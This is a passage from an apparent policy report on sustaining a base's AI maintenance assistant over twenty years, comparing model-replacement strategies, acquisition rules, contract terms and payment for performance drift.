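- Building for replacement takes 500 hours to write the standard connection and 500 to record the right answer for every test case. A program can then grade four-fifths of the drafts, which leaves people with 100 hours of grading per test. Updating a tenth of the cases at each replacement takes another 50 hours.
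- A base that builds for replacement keeps a main model and one substitute, and tests both.

| Strategy | Hours of work over 20 years | Other main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | About 10,000 | Four servers | The model never improves |
| Follow | About 8,000 | One subscription | The supplier sets the schedule |
| Build for replacement | About 5,000 | Two subscriptions | The base must keep its test answers correct |

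Most of the saving comes from automatic grading, which a base that follows one supplier could also use. Following one supplier would then take about 3,600 hours. The other 1,400 hours go toward the ability to leave the supplier, which the department lacked when it had to replace Claude.

Freezing costs the most here because one base pays for its own administrator. If ten bases shared a server, each base would need about 2,800 hours, and freezing would be the cheapest option.

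Freezing a system can work for a very long time when its task doesn't change. An American nuclear command network used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, but few outsiders could reach it. The assistant reads notes and bulletins from many people, so a model frozen in 2026 would face twenty years of new tricks for hiding instructions in those documents.

The base can use a different strategy for each model. It could freeze the fault predictor and retrain it only when there is evidence that its performance has declined. The language model is a better candidate for replacement, because competing products do much the same job and are still improving quickly.

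### New models within 30 days

In its artificial intelligence strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) tells the CDAO to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This ability is to be a primary criterion in future purchases of models. The strategy requires the department to be able to move that fast, but doesn't order every programme to switch models every time.

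If the base switched to every new version and its supplier released four a year, it would test 80 models in 20 years. Using the long test and hand grading for all of them would take 40,000 hours. Even one long test would take three graders all of the 30 days, leaving no time to fix faults or train planners.

Courtney reports that authorisations routinely take three to six months or more in all three services he examined. This delay affects new systems most, because replacing a model in an approved system usually requires a new authorisation only if the risk changes.

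Government clouds can also get models late. In June 2026, the newest OpenAI model on Microsoft's retirement schedule for Azure Government was a version of GPT-5.1 dated November 2025. OpenAI's own list includes a small GPT-5.4 model dated March 2026, so Azure Government was missing the 30-day target for at least one model.

To reconcile speed with safety, Courtney proposes matching the length of review to the risk. Chatbots for office work would go through automated checks in 72 hours. Tools for logistics and predictive maintenance would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them. Safety-critical systems would still need a full assurance case. The base's assistant fits the middle group by purpose, but an order to shut down a sprinkler pump is safety-critical. Classifying the whole tool by its purpose would therefore set too low a standard for its most dangerous orders.

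The base could classify the orders instead. A new model could start drafting orders for air filters after 59 error-free drafts, which rule out a 5% failure rate and take about ten hours to grade. The old model would keep drafting orders for fire pumps until the new one had passed the long test. If the supplier kept both models running, the base would be able to use the new one for most of its work within a week.

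The strategy also helps with replacement by telling programme managers to insist on modular designs, documented well enough for another company to connect a component without the main contractor's help. But its monthly reports track how fast the department deploys new tools, and Courtney points out that they contain little about tools already in service that may be drifting. Courtney recommends automatic drift monitoring, with quarterly joint test reviews for tools in the strategy's priority projects.

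### Gaps in the software acquisition pathway

The department prefers to buy software through the software acquisition pathway, which dates from 2020. A team makes a plan, then delivers working software in short cycles and adjusts it as users respond. This approach suits the assistant better than a fixed list of requirements, but the pathway wasn't designed around trained models.

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the pathway and its supporting documents tell a team enough to buy an AI-enabled capability. They took two invented programmes through the planning phase: an AI tool that recommends targets from images, radar and intercepted signals, and an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights. They rated the guidance on five subjects as explicit, partial or absent.

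For the targeting tool, only the testing guidance was explicit, and that depended on extra CDAO documents. Guidance on data rights, cybersecurity and traceability, maintenance, and human oversight was partial. The same documents were generally sufficient for the flight planner, which suggests most of the gaps come from the trained model rather than the pathway.

The maintenance gap matters most for a long service life. A team must write a product support strategy, but the pathway has no standard for detecting drift or for deciding when to retrain a model or seek a new authorisation. Lugo and Davis warn that teams may therefore treat a new model like an ordinary software update. On the base, a new language model could go through the same checks as the ten-minute repair to the chiller's temperature reading.

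One person did all the rating in the study, which covers plans but not what happens when teams carry them out. Its list of documents dates from November 2025 and leaves out Manual 5000.101, which directs programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger more testing. The study also doesn't cover instruction 8430.01, which took effect later and requires continuous monitoring. For the fault predictor, the gap is therefore probably smaller than the study suggests. It remains large for the language model, because the manual excludes generative AI and the instruction sets no threshold for acting on bad results.

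The study recommends a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with product support strategies that set triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and reauthorisation. The base can put these triggers in its own plan without waiting for the reform. For example, it could require a 299-draft test whenever the stability index passes 0.25, and a return to manual drafting if the test finds a wrong sprinkler pump.

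### What the contract has to include

A base's plan does not bind its suppliers, so anything the base needs from them has to be in the contract. In March 2021 GAO reported that three of the five weapon programmes it reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements in their contracts when the department awarded them. Adding a requirement later usually costs more, because the department has to negotiate with a company that already has the work. At the time, only the Air Force had service-wide guidance on writing cybersecurity requirements into contracts, and GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps issue their own.

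The rules have since become firmer. The Department of War's instruction now calls for measurable and testable software requirements, including for cybersecurity, and requires testers to check that a product meets the technical requirements in its contract. Testers can do this only if the contract contains such requirements. The instruction doesn't show how many contracts now do, so GAO's finding is good evidence that the problem existed, but not of how large it is now.

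The table compares what the base might ask for with what the instruction provides.

| Subject | A possible term for the assistant | What instruction 8430.01 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Fewer than 1% bad drafts on the base's own cases, under a written definition of failure | The organisation must set benchmarks, check them before deployment and monitor them |
| Model changes | Eight months' notice, and no change without the base's approval | No specific notice period |
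| Test access | Old and new models available side by side for 90 days at impact level 5 | Contracts must give the government access to relevant metrics and their supporting data |
| Data and intellectual property | The base may let another company retrain the fault predictor | The government needs enough rights to run, maintain, modify and secure the software |
| Vulnerabilities | A report within 24 hours of finding a serious flaw | Suppliers must report critical or exploited flaws by a deadline the CIO sets |
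| Exit | Six months' help, records in an open format, then deletion of the supplier's copies | Contracts for online software *should* include data export and exit help |

The eight months allow one month for testing, up to six for a new authorisation if the official wants one, and one for running the old and new models together. A small customer may not be able to get that much time from a large supplier. Azure Government partly solves the problem by setting a model's retirement date at launch, so the base can plan well ahead.

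Test access is harder to arrange. Microsoft lets customers try a replacement model in its commercial cloud about 90 days before the old one retires, but the base can't send controlled unclassified records there. It could test only with invented records for the first 60 days, leaving 30 days to test with real ones, so the contract should ask for a longer overlap at level 5.

The base's ability to change contractors depends on data rights. To retrain the fault predictor, a new company needs the sensor records, the labels that show which pumps failed, the training code and permission to use them all. Lugo and Davis warn that a programme may secure its data and the rights to it but still lack the labels and documentation that retraining requires. Courtney adds that commercial licences can restrict a product to particular programmes, users or environments. A second base might therefore need a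 new licence even though the same department paid for the first one.

Lugo and Davis also describe the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, a government-wide source of contract terms. The memorandum supports continuing tests on data the agency controls, rules for returning to an earlier version, and performance standards that a new version must meet before deployment. It exempts national security systems, but a maintenance assistant probably isn't one.

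The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) is more demanding. It requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company has the capability to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that rents out a model running on its own computers always has that capability. A contract can forbid its use, but removing it would require a copy of the model on servers the government controls.

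Read literally, the memorandum favours models that the government holds, and it conflicts with routine retirement dates and automatic upgrades. The White House also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, with exceptions of up to a year. Officials seem unlikely to treat every scheduled retirement as a breach, but the base should still settle the question in writing, because the memorandum is addressed to agencies and doesn't give a supplier a notice period.

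### Who pays when performance falls

Suppose the assistant passes its test in January with under 1% bad drafts, but the rate rises to 3% by September. Under the standard federal clause for fixed-price supplies, acceptance is final except for hidden defects, fraud and gross mistakes that amount to fraud. The base may therefore have to pay for the repair unless it negotiated better terms in the original contract.

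The fair answer depends on the cause, and the base can often find it by rerunning the January cases:

- If the assistant now fails cases that it passed in January, the supplier has probably changed the model, or the contractor has changed the code. Whoever made the change should pay.
- If it still passes them but fails recent cases, the base's equipment, notes or procedures have probably changed. The base should pay for the update unless its maintenance fee already covers such changes.
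- If it fails on a kind of case that always existed but was missing from the January test, such as identical pumps, both sides have an argument. The contractor can answer that the base accepted the test. The base can answer that the fault was hidden.

The last dispute is the hardest to resolve afterwards, so the contract should specify which equipment and situations the performance promise covers. For example, a promise about "the base's 300 buildings" covers twin pumps in those buildings even if nobody tested them.

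The base's contract is with the contractor, which rents the language model on the supplier's standard terms. If the contractor promises the base eight months' notice but gets only 60 days from the supplier, it has to cover the other six months by keeping a substitute ready. A sensible contractor will charge for that, so if the price seems suspiciously low, the programme manager should ask how the contractor plans to keep the promise.

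Compensation may not cover the loss. At a 3% failure rate, the assistant produces 12 bad drafts a day instead of four. If each of the extra eight takes ten minutes to rewrite, planners lose about 27 hours over 20 working days, while a 5% refund on a $4,000 monthly subscription would be $200. An ordinary refund would not pay for a burned hangar either, and a commercial supplier is unlikely to accept liability for one.

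Because the base rents the model as a continuing service, it can tie each month's payment to that month's error rate. It could pay in full if the rate is below 1%, pay less if it is between 1% and 3%, and stop using the model without a penalty if it is above 3%. The right to leave is probably worth more than the lower price, as long as a substitute is ready.
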